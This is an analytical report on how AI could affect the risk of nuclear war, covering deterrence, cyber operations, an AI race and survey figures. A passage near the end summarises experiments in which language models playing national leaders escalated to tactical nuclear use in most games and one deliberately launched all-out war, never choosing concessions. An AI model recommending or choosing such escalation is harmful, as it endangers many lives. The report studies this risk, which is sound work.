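A government could keep every AI system out of NC3 and still face a different risk of nuclear war because of AI. A rival might use AI to look for its submarines, or its own air force might use AI to choose targets near an enemy's missile bases. Most of these effects work through war between nuclear-armed states, so it helps to split the risk into steps:

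annual rate of catastrophe = P(war) × P(nuclear use, given war) × P(catastrophe, given use).

Suppose, for illustration, that such a war has a 2% chance of starting each year, a 10% chance of turning nuclear if it starts, and a 25% chance of becoming a nuclear catastrophe if it turns nuclear. The annual rate is then 0.2% for nuclear use and 0.05% for catastrophe. If AI makes such a war 10% more likely to start and 20% more likely to turn nuclear, it multiplies both rates by 1.1 × 1.2, or 1.32.

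| Pathway | What it mainly changes | What the comparison world must lack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and striking hidden nuclear forces | Chance that war turns nuclear, scale of use | Military AI, and civilian AI that helps to design weapons |
| Faster conventional fighting | Chance that war turns nuclear | Military AI |
| Cyber operations against shared systems | Chance of war, chance that it turns nuclear | Military AI, and civilian models that find software flaws |
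| False information in a crisis | Chance of war, chance that it turns nuclear | Civilian as well as military AI |
| Competition for advanced AI | Chance of war | The race to build AI |

Removing AI from NC3 would leave all five pathways in place. It is unclear what removing "military AI" would cover, because an engineer can design a missile with the same commercial model that a student uses for homework.

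### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile silos are in known locations, so states that want to be sure they can retaliate after a nuclear attack hide some of their weapons. China and Russia, for example, keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons by searching satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than human analysts can, and by combining faint traces from several sensors.

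Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and an interceptor cost $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

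Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts he uses, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22%, and production 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. He points out that production includes a good deal of office work and that military contractors spend more on paperwork than commercial ones, but manufacturers would still have to pay for materials and factory labour.

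Disarming a rival also requires near-perfect tracking. If the rival has n submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent probability q of sinking each one, the chance of sinking them all is q^n.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | 1 at sea | 4 at sea | 10 at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

One surviving submarine could be enough to deter an attack, since it can carry a large number of warheads. However, the attacker's chances of sinking each submarine may not be independent. If an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, but relies on a sensing method that works against either all of them or none, it has a 90% chance of sinking all ten and a 10% chance that all ten survive.

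More computing does not remove the physical limits of ocean sensing. Radar satellites can detect the surface wake of a moving submarine, but only in certain conditions. Lasers can detect a stationary one down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Pimpale accepts that both methods can locate a submarine only temporarily, and that continuous tracking would require underwater drones, which do not yet operate well on their own. A submarine crew might respond by slowing down, diving deeper or staying under cloud.

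Decoys are a cheap defence on land. If ten real launchers sit among 90 convincing dummies, an attacker has 100 targets to hit. AI might help the attacker tell them apart, but it might equally help the defender make better dummies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would struggle to overcome them. The paper also notes that AI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects.

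A disarming strike on a large and varied arsenal therefore looks unlikely in the next few years. The risk looks greater for a state with one submarine on patrol or a few dozen mobile launchers.

### How fear of a first strike could lead to one

States may react long before a rival can disarm them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that merely appearing to have this capability could undermine deterrence.

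A simple model shows when a frightened leader would have a reason to fire first. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack, H the harm if the rival strikes first, and F the harm from a war that the leader starts. If no attack comes, waiting costs nothing, so its expected cost is pH. Firing first looks better only if

p > F ÷ H.

If the rival can retaliate in full, starting the war (F) is almost as bad as being attacked (H). With F at 95 and H at 100, the leader would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack to justify firing first. If AI let the leader destroy most of the rival's weapons, F might fall to 40 and the threshold to 40%. So the pressure to fire first is greatest when each side can disarm the other. A weak state that can't disarm its rival gains much less from an all-out first strike, however vulnerable its own weapons are.

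A weak state still has other ways to protect its deterrent, several of them dangerous. It might rely more on launch on warning, or fire a few weapons early in a conventional war, hoping to frighten the enemy into stopping before it destroys the rest. Some participants in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues thought China could face this "use it or lose it" dilemma in a war over Taiwan.

A state might also give more commanders the authority to launch, so that an attack on the capital could not prevent retaliation. If, for illustration, 20 commanders have that authority in a crisis and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it without good reason, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. India and Pakistan keep warheads for land-based weapons separate from the missiles, and one proposal in the 2024 survey would formalise this practice. If either came to fear a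 disarming strike, it would have a reason to give up the practice and put them together.

Building more weapons is safer in the short run, but it increases the number available if deterrence fails. Greater accuracy, by contrast, could limit the scale of a war. Pimpale suggests that precise, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be more willing to order one, so AI could make nuclear use more likely but less likely to become a catastrophe. If the strike failed to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, the retaliation could still kill millions.

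### Why visible submarines did not move the median forecast

Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would change if ballistic missile submarines became more detectable by 2030. The median answer was a multiplier of 1, meaning no change. Many participants expected an effect but disagreed about its direction.

Easier detection of submarines could plausibly raise or lower the risk of nuclear use. It threatens the forces that let a state wait out an alarm, but it could also reassure a government that no enemy submarine is close to its coast. That condition sharply reduced the risk of inadvertent war in the model by Barrett and colleagues. The effect probably also depends on whose submarines become easier to find, because some states have no other secure force while others could fall back on hundreds of missiles on land.

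The median multiplier can be 1 even when the average risk is higher. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 45% of respondents left their forecast unchanged, 30% raised it by half and 25% cut it by a tenth. The median multiplier would be 1, but the mean would be 1.125. The median is therefore a poor summary when people disagree about whether the risk goes up or down.

The result is still a useful check on the more alarming arguments, because people who had thought about nuclear war for years did not, as a group, consider visible submarines a danger comparable to a war between Russia and the United States. But we can't infer from it what they would think of a rival that could track every submarine and mobile missile at once.

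### Conventional war at machine speed

The same participants raised their forecasts slightly for a case in which nuclear and conventional forces share more equipment and sites, which they called greater "entanglement". China's DF-26 missile and Russia's Kinzhal can reportedly carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The United States and Russia have both said they would consider a nuclear response to an attack on their early-warning satellites.

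AI can increase the number of conventional strikes, any of which might hit something that conventional and nuclear forces share. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how American and Israeli forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and select targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. AI Frontiers notes that nobody has tied this use of AI to nuclear escalation. The war is evidence of how quickly forces can strike with AI-assisted targeting, but not of how a nuclear-armed state would react to strikes at that pace, since Iran had no nuclear weapons.

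To see why the pace could matter, suppose that one strike in 10,000 hits something the enemy regards as part of its nuclear forces.

| Strikes in the campaign | Chance per strike of hitting nuclear forces | Chance of at least one such hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 18% |

In this example, if AI makes five times as many strikes possible, the danger per war will rise unless each strike becomes five times less likely to hit nuclear forces. AI might reduce the chance that much, since armed forces want it partly to identify targets better. A faster campaign might instead involve the same number of strikes over fewer days. The number of mistakes would then stay the same, but leaders would have less time to explain each one to the enemy.

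Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that large numbers of autonomous weapons could do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened a much larger response to stop the attacks. These weapons could also attack command centres and nuclear weapons directly. Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers did not lead to nuclear use, but a few isolated raids are weak evidence of what would happen after hundreds in a week.

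Newer missiles may also leave less time for decisions. AI Frontiers argues that boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre on their way to the target, could cut the time to verify an attack and respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The target has less time because these weapons can steer around sensors and defences and so are detected later, though they don't fly much faster than ordinary long-range missiles. A state with infrared satellites could still see the rocket launch, but it might not know where the weapon was heading. It is unclear how much of the manoeuvring depends on machine learning, so only part of any lost time belongs in AI's share of the risk.

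AI Frontiers adds that leaders may overrate the advantage of attacking first. Before the First World War, governments believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but both favoured the defender, which contributed to four years of trench warfare. Generals who expect AI to reward the side that moves first could make a similar mistake. The analogy explains how leaders might misjudge AI's effect, but it is not evidence of how often they will.

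### Cyber operations and false information

Where conventional and nuclear forces share networks, an intruder trying to disable air defences may also enter a system that carries nuclear warnings. A defender who sees the intrusion cannot tell whether its purpose is spying, conventional attack or preparation for a nuclear first strike. Williams and colleagues found no existing agreement that bans cyberattacks on NC3. They also note, in background material for one question, that replacing old systems or using the same software in more places could make nuclear command more vulnerable.

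North Korea illustrates the danger of casting doubt on a rival's weapons. Media reports citing American officials suggest that the United States is developing "left of launch" attacks, which would stop a missile before it fires, for example by hacking. Critics argue that a North Korean leader who doubted that his weapons would work later might use them sooner. One proposal in the 2024 survey was for the United States to renounce such attacks, but the researchers acknowledged concerns that nobody would believe the promise.

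AI makes software flaws easier to find. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he thinks flaws like those Anthropic's Mythos model has found could help an attacker confuse or delay it. Whether such models help attackers or defenders more may depend on how quickly armed forces can update old equipment.

Secret intrusions could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe a confrontation in which one side has secretly compromised the other's systems. Both sides are confident, the attacker because of the sabotage and the victim because it hasn't noticed it, so each may refuse a compromise that it would have accepted if it had known the true balance. AI adds to this uncertainty. Analysts can count a rival's missiles and ships, but they have no reliable way to estimate how much military strength its models and data centres provide.

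False information could have the same effect. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. In a crisis, a faked video of a massacre or of missiles leaving their base could increase public pressure to attack or seem to confirm a mistaken warning. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight could release such a video.

Still, sharing a fake image is a much smaller step than ordering an attack because of one. Governments have their own satellites and intelligence services, and widespread fakery may make officials more sceptical of anything they see online. Leaders also misjudged their rivals before AI, as with the Cold War "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist. Nobody has measured how much AI adds to such errors in decisions about war.

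### The argument for attacking before a rival pulls ahead

Competition for advanced AI could cause a war even if no armed force had yet used the technology in question. The concern is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people at nearly every intellectual task, or the superintelligence that might follow. The argument for preventive war has five premises:

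1. A state that gets far enough ahead will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough power to dominate all the others.
2. A state that is falling behind will recognise this in time to act.
3. The leading state can't make a believable promise not to use its advantage.
4. An attack could stop or seriously delay the leader's programme.
5. The lagging state would rather accept the cost of attacking than the risk of domination.

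The third premise comes from Fearon's work on why rational states fight, which *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies to periods of very rapid AI progress. Two states would usually both do better with a bargain than with a war. But a state that expects to be overwhelmingly strong next year could then break this year's promise without fear of punishment, so its rival may conclude that it should fight while it still can. The essay adds that this reasoning could start a war before the feared technology exists.

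A rough test for whether an attack would make sense to the lagging state is

e × D × L > C,

where D is the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if left alone, L is the loss from domination, e is the proportion of D that an attack would eliminate, and C is the expected cost of attacking. Suppose, for illustration, that a full nuclear war counts as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss of 50. If D is 40% and e is 50%, an attack prevents an expected loss of 10. If nuclear war is its only cost, the attack is worthwhile only if it has less than a 10% chance of causing one.

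### Why such an attack may be unattractive

Several counterarguments make D smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance will be decisive. A large lead might be decisive, but it would be hard to keep, since competitors can steal models or train their own on the leader's output. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop the most capable states. Turning better software into military power also takes time, because armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which have to be built.

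Other factors reduce e. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme. Missiles could destroy data centres, but a state might have copies of its models elsewhere. If D were 10% and e were 20%, the expected benefit in the example would fall from 10 to 1, and even a 1% chance of nuclear war would be too great a risk.

Nuclear deterrence affects both sides of the inequality. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons, so attacking the other could be disastrous for either. Drawing on a RAND working paper about preventive attack, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Deterrence also limits L. China has kept a deterrent with about a sixth as many warheads as the United States. If its missiles could still reach American cities,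 a large American lead in AI would be unwelcome to China but would not let the United States dominate it. The case for preventive war is therefore much weaker if Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals will stay hard to neutralise.

These are good reasons to think a deliberate war over AI is unlikely, but leaders act on what they believe about D and L. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But they also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

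Sabotage is a more likely first step than open war. A lagging state might disrupt the leader's chip supplies, corrupt its training data or interfere with its training runs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the prospect of sabotage makes a decisive lead harder to achieve. But it also makes confrontation more likely, because sabotage could start a conflict. Pimpale argues that sabotage would work only if done early, which would give a worried government a reason to act before it was sure of the danger.

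The race could also aggravate disputes that already exist. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think competition over AI would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The 2024 survey implied that the median expert thought the risk of catastrophe about four times as high with a Chinese invasion by 2030 as without one. If the race raised the chance of an invasion from 20% to 25%, the overall risk would change by a factor of

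(0.75 + 0.25 × 4) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 4) = 1.09.

The race would then account for about 9% of the risk through this route alone. The five-point increase is invented, and even if it is right, 9% is probably too high because the factor of four is not purely causal. Depending on how leaders view the technology, the race could also give them a reason for restraint, since a war might destroy Taiwan's factories.

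### Verification and better intelligence

AI could also make war less likely by reducing the uncertainty that leads states to fight. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms-control agreements and reduce human errors of judgement. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes AI inspectors that both sides trust. An inspector could examine a military site and report only whether it complied with a treaty, which would help when states refuse human inspectors for fear of spying. The essay also suggests that an AI arbiter could one day enforce agreements that neither side could otherwise rely on, although it says current systems are far from trustworthy enough.

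Better intelligence would help most when a state's intentions are more peaceful than its rival fears. But satellites used to count mobile missiles for a treaty could also guide an attack on them. Governments might reduce this danger by delaying the data or sharing only totals, so that an inspector could confirm the number of launchers without revealing their locations.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the dangers will arrive before these tools are good and trusted enough to help. For anyone who has no idea which effects will prevail, it suggests initially assuming that a tenfold decrease in the risk of nuclear war is as likely as a tenfold increase. This assumption raises the expected risk about fivefold, because the average of 0.1 and 10 is 5.05. If the annual risk without AI were 0.4%, the two outcomes would be 0.04% and 4%, and the expected risk would be about 2%. The tenfold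 range is only a guess, but the expected risk rises whenever an increase and a decrease by the same factor are equally likely, because the risk has much more room to rise than to fall. In this example, it can fall by at most 0.4 percentage points.

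## What surveys and simulated crises say about the size of the effect

Few published figures could narrow a range of tenfold in either direction. The most direct one comes from the 2024 survey, in which Williams and colleagues asked how restricting AI in NC3 would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in imaginary crises and counted how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. The counts are alarming, but estimating the real risk from them takes several more steps, most of which nobody has measured.

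### The survey question about AI

Under the policy in the survey, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would develop a joint framework by January 2027 for assessing the risk of using an AI model in NC3. The framework would cover features of the model, such as its error rate and vulnerability to cyberattack, and features of its use, such as the importance of the task and how independently the system operates. The five countries would then declare a moratorium on any use they agreed was too risky. They would also start talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against NC3.

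| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median relative risk with the policy | 0.80 (94 people) | 0.93 (37 people) |
| Middle half of answers | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Median absolute reduction | 0.5 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |
| Middle half of answers | 0 to 3 points | 0.004 to 0.2 points |
| Expected a lower risk | 78% | 86% |
| Expected no effect | 22% | 14% |
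| Median chance that the five adopt the policy | 20% | 9% |

No participant expected the policy to raise the risk. A quarter of the experts expected it to cut the risk by 40% or more, and another quarter expected a cut of 4% or less.

If the policy worked only by removing high-risk AI, the experts' median would imply that this AI accounts for 20% of the risk, with a relative risk of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80). The superforecasters' median would imply a share of 7% and a relative risk of 1.08.

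Like the survey's other multipliers, these figures need a small correction, because the overall forecast already allowed for some chance of adoption. With the experts' 20% chance of adoption, the risk without the policy is (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.05 times the overall forecast. The policy would then remove 24% of the risk that would exist without it. (The 20% refers to adoption by 2030, three years after the original deadline, so this correction is approximate.)

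Some participants mentioned AI when they explained their forecasts of an inadvertent detonation. One thought that better satellites would reduce the danger, but that more automation, and perhaps AI, would increase it through bugs and cyberattacks. Another wrote that if no inadvertent strike happened by 2030, it would be partly because governments had not given AI too large a role in their decisions.

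### Why the answer is not AI's share of the risk

The survey question omits most of the ways AI could affect nuclear risk, because the moratorium excludes four nuclear-armed states and all conventional forces. If AI adds to the risk in the omitted ways, its total share is higher than the survey figure.

The share of the risk due to AI in NC3 could also be lower than the moratorium's effect, because the moratorium would remove only the uses that the five powers considered dangerous. Suppose the total risk is 100 units, high-risk AI in NC3 adds 20 of them, and permitted uses, such as filtering out false alarms, keep the total from being 15 units higher. The moratorium would cut the risk to 80 units. Removing all AI from NC3 would cut it only to 95, so AI in NC3 would account for 5% of the risk.

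Some of the benefit could also come from cooperation. Five rival governments that had compared the weaknesses of their warning systems would probably understand one another better in a crisis, which would reduce the risk of war even if AI had added nothing to it. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only causal effects, but that instruction doesn't exclude this benefit, because the policy would have caused the better understanding.

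Participants also had to guess how far governments would comply. The policy required the five to declare a moratorium, but its description did not mention inspections. Someone who thought full compliance would cut the risk by 40% but expected governments to remove only half of the dangerous systems would have answered about 20%.

The experts' other answers are another reason for caution. Their median estimates of how much each of the six general policies would cut the risk all fell between 9% and 25%. The median was 20% for reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental and inadvertent use, the same as for the AI policy, and 10% for ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The experts may have credited any sensible proposal with a moderate benefit. The separate cuts also add up to 94%, compared with 50% for the whole package. Scaling down the AI policy's cut in the same proportion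 gives 20% × 50/94, or about 11%.

The survey suggests that specialists in 2024 thought risky AI in NC3 accounted for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the nuclear risk over the following two decades. It is much weaker evidence about the share due to AI as a whole.

### Why a fifth of 5% is not half a point

A fifth of the experts' median forecast of 5% is one percentage point, but their median reduction was half a percentage point. There was a similar gap for the crisis communications network. An example with three hypothetical experts shows how it arises.

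| | Forecast of catastrophe | Relative cut | Absolute cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| Expert B | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Expert C | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| Median | 5% | 20% | 0.5 points |

Multiplying the first two medians combines Expert B's forecast with Expert C's opinion of the policy, but no expert in the example holds both views. In the real survey, the median absolute cut also includes two experts who had no relative cut to report because they put the chance of a catastrophe at zero.

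An analyst should use the relative cut to estimate AI's share of the risk and the absolute cut to estimate how much risk the policy would remove. A cut of half a percentage point over the 20.7 years to 2045 is about 0.024 points a year, or one catastrophe prevented roughly every 4,000 years. The superforecasters' cut of 0.04 points is equivalent to one prevented roughly every 50,000 years. The two groups' relative cuts differ by a factor of three, but their absolute cuts differ by a factor of twelve because the superforecasters started from a much lower risk.

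### Adoption and disclosure

AI in NC3 can't directly affect the risk until armed forces install it, and outsiders may not find out when they do. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) reported forecasts of such adoption from a project by the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus. The forecasters were among the most accurate 2% on Metaculus. They estimated the chance that a country would make a neural network (the type of program behind most modern machine learning) an essential component of its NC3 by January 2028, and that credible public reports would confirm this by January 2038. Their median estimates were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

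These figures combine two probabilities:

P(adopted and reported) = P(adopted) × P(reported, given adopted).

One forecaster gave both parts separately. The last two rows of the table follow from that forecaster's answers.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance of public reports by 2038, given adoption | 35% | 15% |
| Chance of both | 21% | 10.5% |
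| Chance of adoption if no reports appear | 49% | 66% |

This forecaster thought China more likely to adopt neural networks but only half as likely to produce a confirmed case. Wehsener and colleagues explain that forecasters saw AI as a strategic priority for China, which also has fewer old systems to work around. The last row is calculated with Bayes' rule, which for China gives 0.7 × 0.85 ÷ (1 − 0.105) ≈ 0.66. About fifteen years without a confirmed case after the forecast would therefore hardly lower this forecaster's belief that China had adopted the technology.

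Using the headline figure as the chance of adoption would therefore understate AI's expected effect. If neural networks in American NC3 raised the risk by 10% once installed, the expected increase would be 6% with a 60% chance of adoption, but only 2% with the headline 20%.

The forecast question also covered specific tasks: planning missile trajectories, selecting and prioritising targets, cleaning up noisy signals, and protecting communications from jamming. It would therefore include a neural network that removed noise from a radio signal but might not include a language model that summarised intelligence for a president, even though the language model could have far more influence on a decision to launch.

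The public evidence in late 2026 is still too general to settle the question. US Strategic Command has said that AI is integral to its mission, which makes American adoption more likely, but this statement doesn't show that a neural network does any of the listed tasks.

Outside analysts disagree about which nuclear-armed states have committed to human control over nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven that have done so in some form, including Russia, India and Pakistan. SIPRI's mid-2025 count implies only five, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave out Russia. The analysts may differ on how formal a statement must be to qualify as a commitment.

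### Language models as national leaders

Experiments on language models in simulated crises are meant to measure something closer to the actual danger. Jensen and colleagues describe an early one, published by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, which used wargames among invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

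Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer contests with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two imaginary nuclear superpowers faced each other, each led by a model. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 14 appearances per model. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike.

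The games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a position on an escalation ladder that the models could not see. The table shows how often each model reached certain rungs.

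| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which means alerts, posturing and demonstrations, in 95% of games. Readers could easily mistake this figure for the rate of nuclear use. The column for tactical use may also overstate how often weapons were fired. Threats of strategic strikes rank above tactical use on the escalation ladder, so a model that went straight to such a threat may be counted as having reached tactical use even if it fired nothing.

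The last column also counts all-out wars that the model did not choose. Payne included random accidents that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and these caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini started an all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. The deliberate rate is therefore one in 42 appearances, or about 2%. Claude's 0% is not very reassuring, because 14 appearances without an all-out war are compatible with a true rate of up to 19% at the usual 95% confidence level.

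Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

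### Language models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for a single recommendation instead of a whole campaign. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers then made different real countries the state that had to decide and varied some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

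In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threatening nuclear force. Gemini recommended using it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini also recommended no escalation most often (58%), so an average level of aggression would describe it poorly.

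The pattern was different on other subjects. When asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. On arms control, GLM and Gemini recommended refusing to cooperate in about 70% of their answers. A model that seems cautious in a crisis could still give advice that makes a later crisis more likely.

### Why the two studies differ so much

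In Payne's games, the models reached tactical nuclear use in 76% of their appearances. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, reached tactical use in 64% of its games, including those against itself, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its benchmark answers.

Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of nuclear use on every turn, its chance of using a nuclear weapon at least once would be

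1 − 0.98^16 = 28%.

To reach 76%, the chance would have to be about 9% per turn. The remaining gap probably comes from the design of the game. Opponents answered escalation with more escalation, and Payne found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. By the time a model considered nuclear use, it might have been losing a war that its own earlier moves had helped to start. Single questions cannot reproduce this process. However, all 21 games continued until one side won, and governments in a real crisis don't have to keep going until that happens.

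### From a simulated choice to an annual risk

Neither 76% nor 2% is the probability that AI will cause a nuclear attack. To see what is missing, suppose that a government asks a language model for advice in a crisis. The added annual risk through this route is roughly

c × a × (m − s) × k,

where

- c is the number of serious crises a year;
- a is the proportion of them in which a leader receives the model's advice in place of advice from human staff;
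- m is the chance that the model recommends nuclear use;
- s is the chance that the human staff would have recommended it;
- k is how much such a recommendation raises the chance that the leader uses a nuclear weapon.

The table assumes 0.35 crises a year, about the rate in Kroenig's data, and AI advice in a quarter of them. The 2% and 76% echo the two studies, and the other values are invented.

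| m | s | k | Added annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 5 points | 0.004 percentage points |
| 2% | 3% | 5 points | −0.004 percentage points |
| 2% | 1% | 50 points | 0.04 percentage points |
| 76% | 1% | 5 points | 0.33 percentage points |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 75 only because they use different experiments. The second row shows that a model that sometimes recommends nuclear use could still lower the risk if the people it replaced would have recommended it more often. The experiments provide estimates of m only, and those estimates depend heavily on how the researchers posed the question.

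### How much depends on the prompt

In the benchmark, the choice of country had the largest effect. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. The models also referred to national policies, and a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers examined closely mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

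Wording mattered less. Adding statements that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

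Models often gave different answers even to identical prompts. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government's procedure for consulting the model could therefore matter as much as which model it uses. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a certain prompt, an officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation. An officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once, but only a 6% chance of seeing it in a majority of the answers.

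Consistency is not the same as safety, though. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. The researchers wrote crises in which nuclear use was a serious option, and most real confrontations never get that far, so averaging over these scenarios doesn't give the rate for the crises governments will actually face. The fixed list of answers may also have excluded some sensible ones. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all subjects, models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, so this flaw seems modest.

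### A role to play and nothing to lose

Payne's models had the power to act, whereas armed forces are more likely to use a language model to summarise reports or draft plans. The game also assigned personalities to the leaders, one of whom had a high tolerance for risk, and the models' choices may simply reflect these personalities. The benchmark is closer to an advisory role, but a system installed by an army would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and might answer differently. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately.

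The games also did not simulate any aftermath. In two of the games with deadlines, a model facing defeat launched a decisive nuclear strike on the final turn, and the game ended there. A player that cares only about winning has nothing more to lose from a reckless gamble at that point, but a real leader would expect retaliation the next day. Payne's result is still a useful warning against giving a system a goal and a deadline without any account of what happens afterwards.

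One part of Payne's study, in which the models had to predict their opponents' moves, is closer to how intelligence staff might use a language model. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a ladder that goes up to 1,000. But the models' predictions failed at some of the most important moments. In two games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, citing its record of restraint. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear attack or issued its final warning, and an accident turned the move into all-out war. A government that relied on such a forecast might see no need to prepare for an attack or offer a compromise, but it would not necessarily be quicker to launch. A high error rate therefore does not by itself show whether using these forecasts would raise or lower the risk.

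### Comparisons with people

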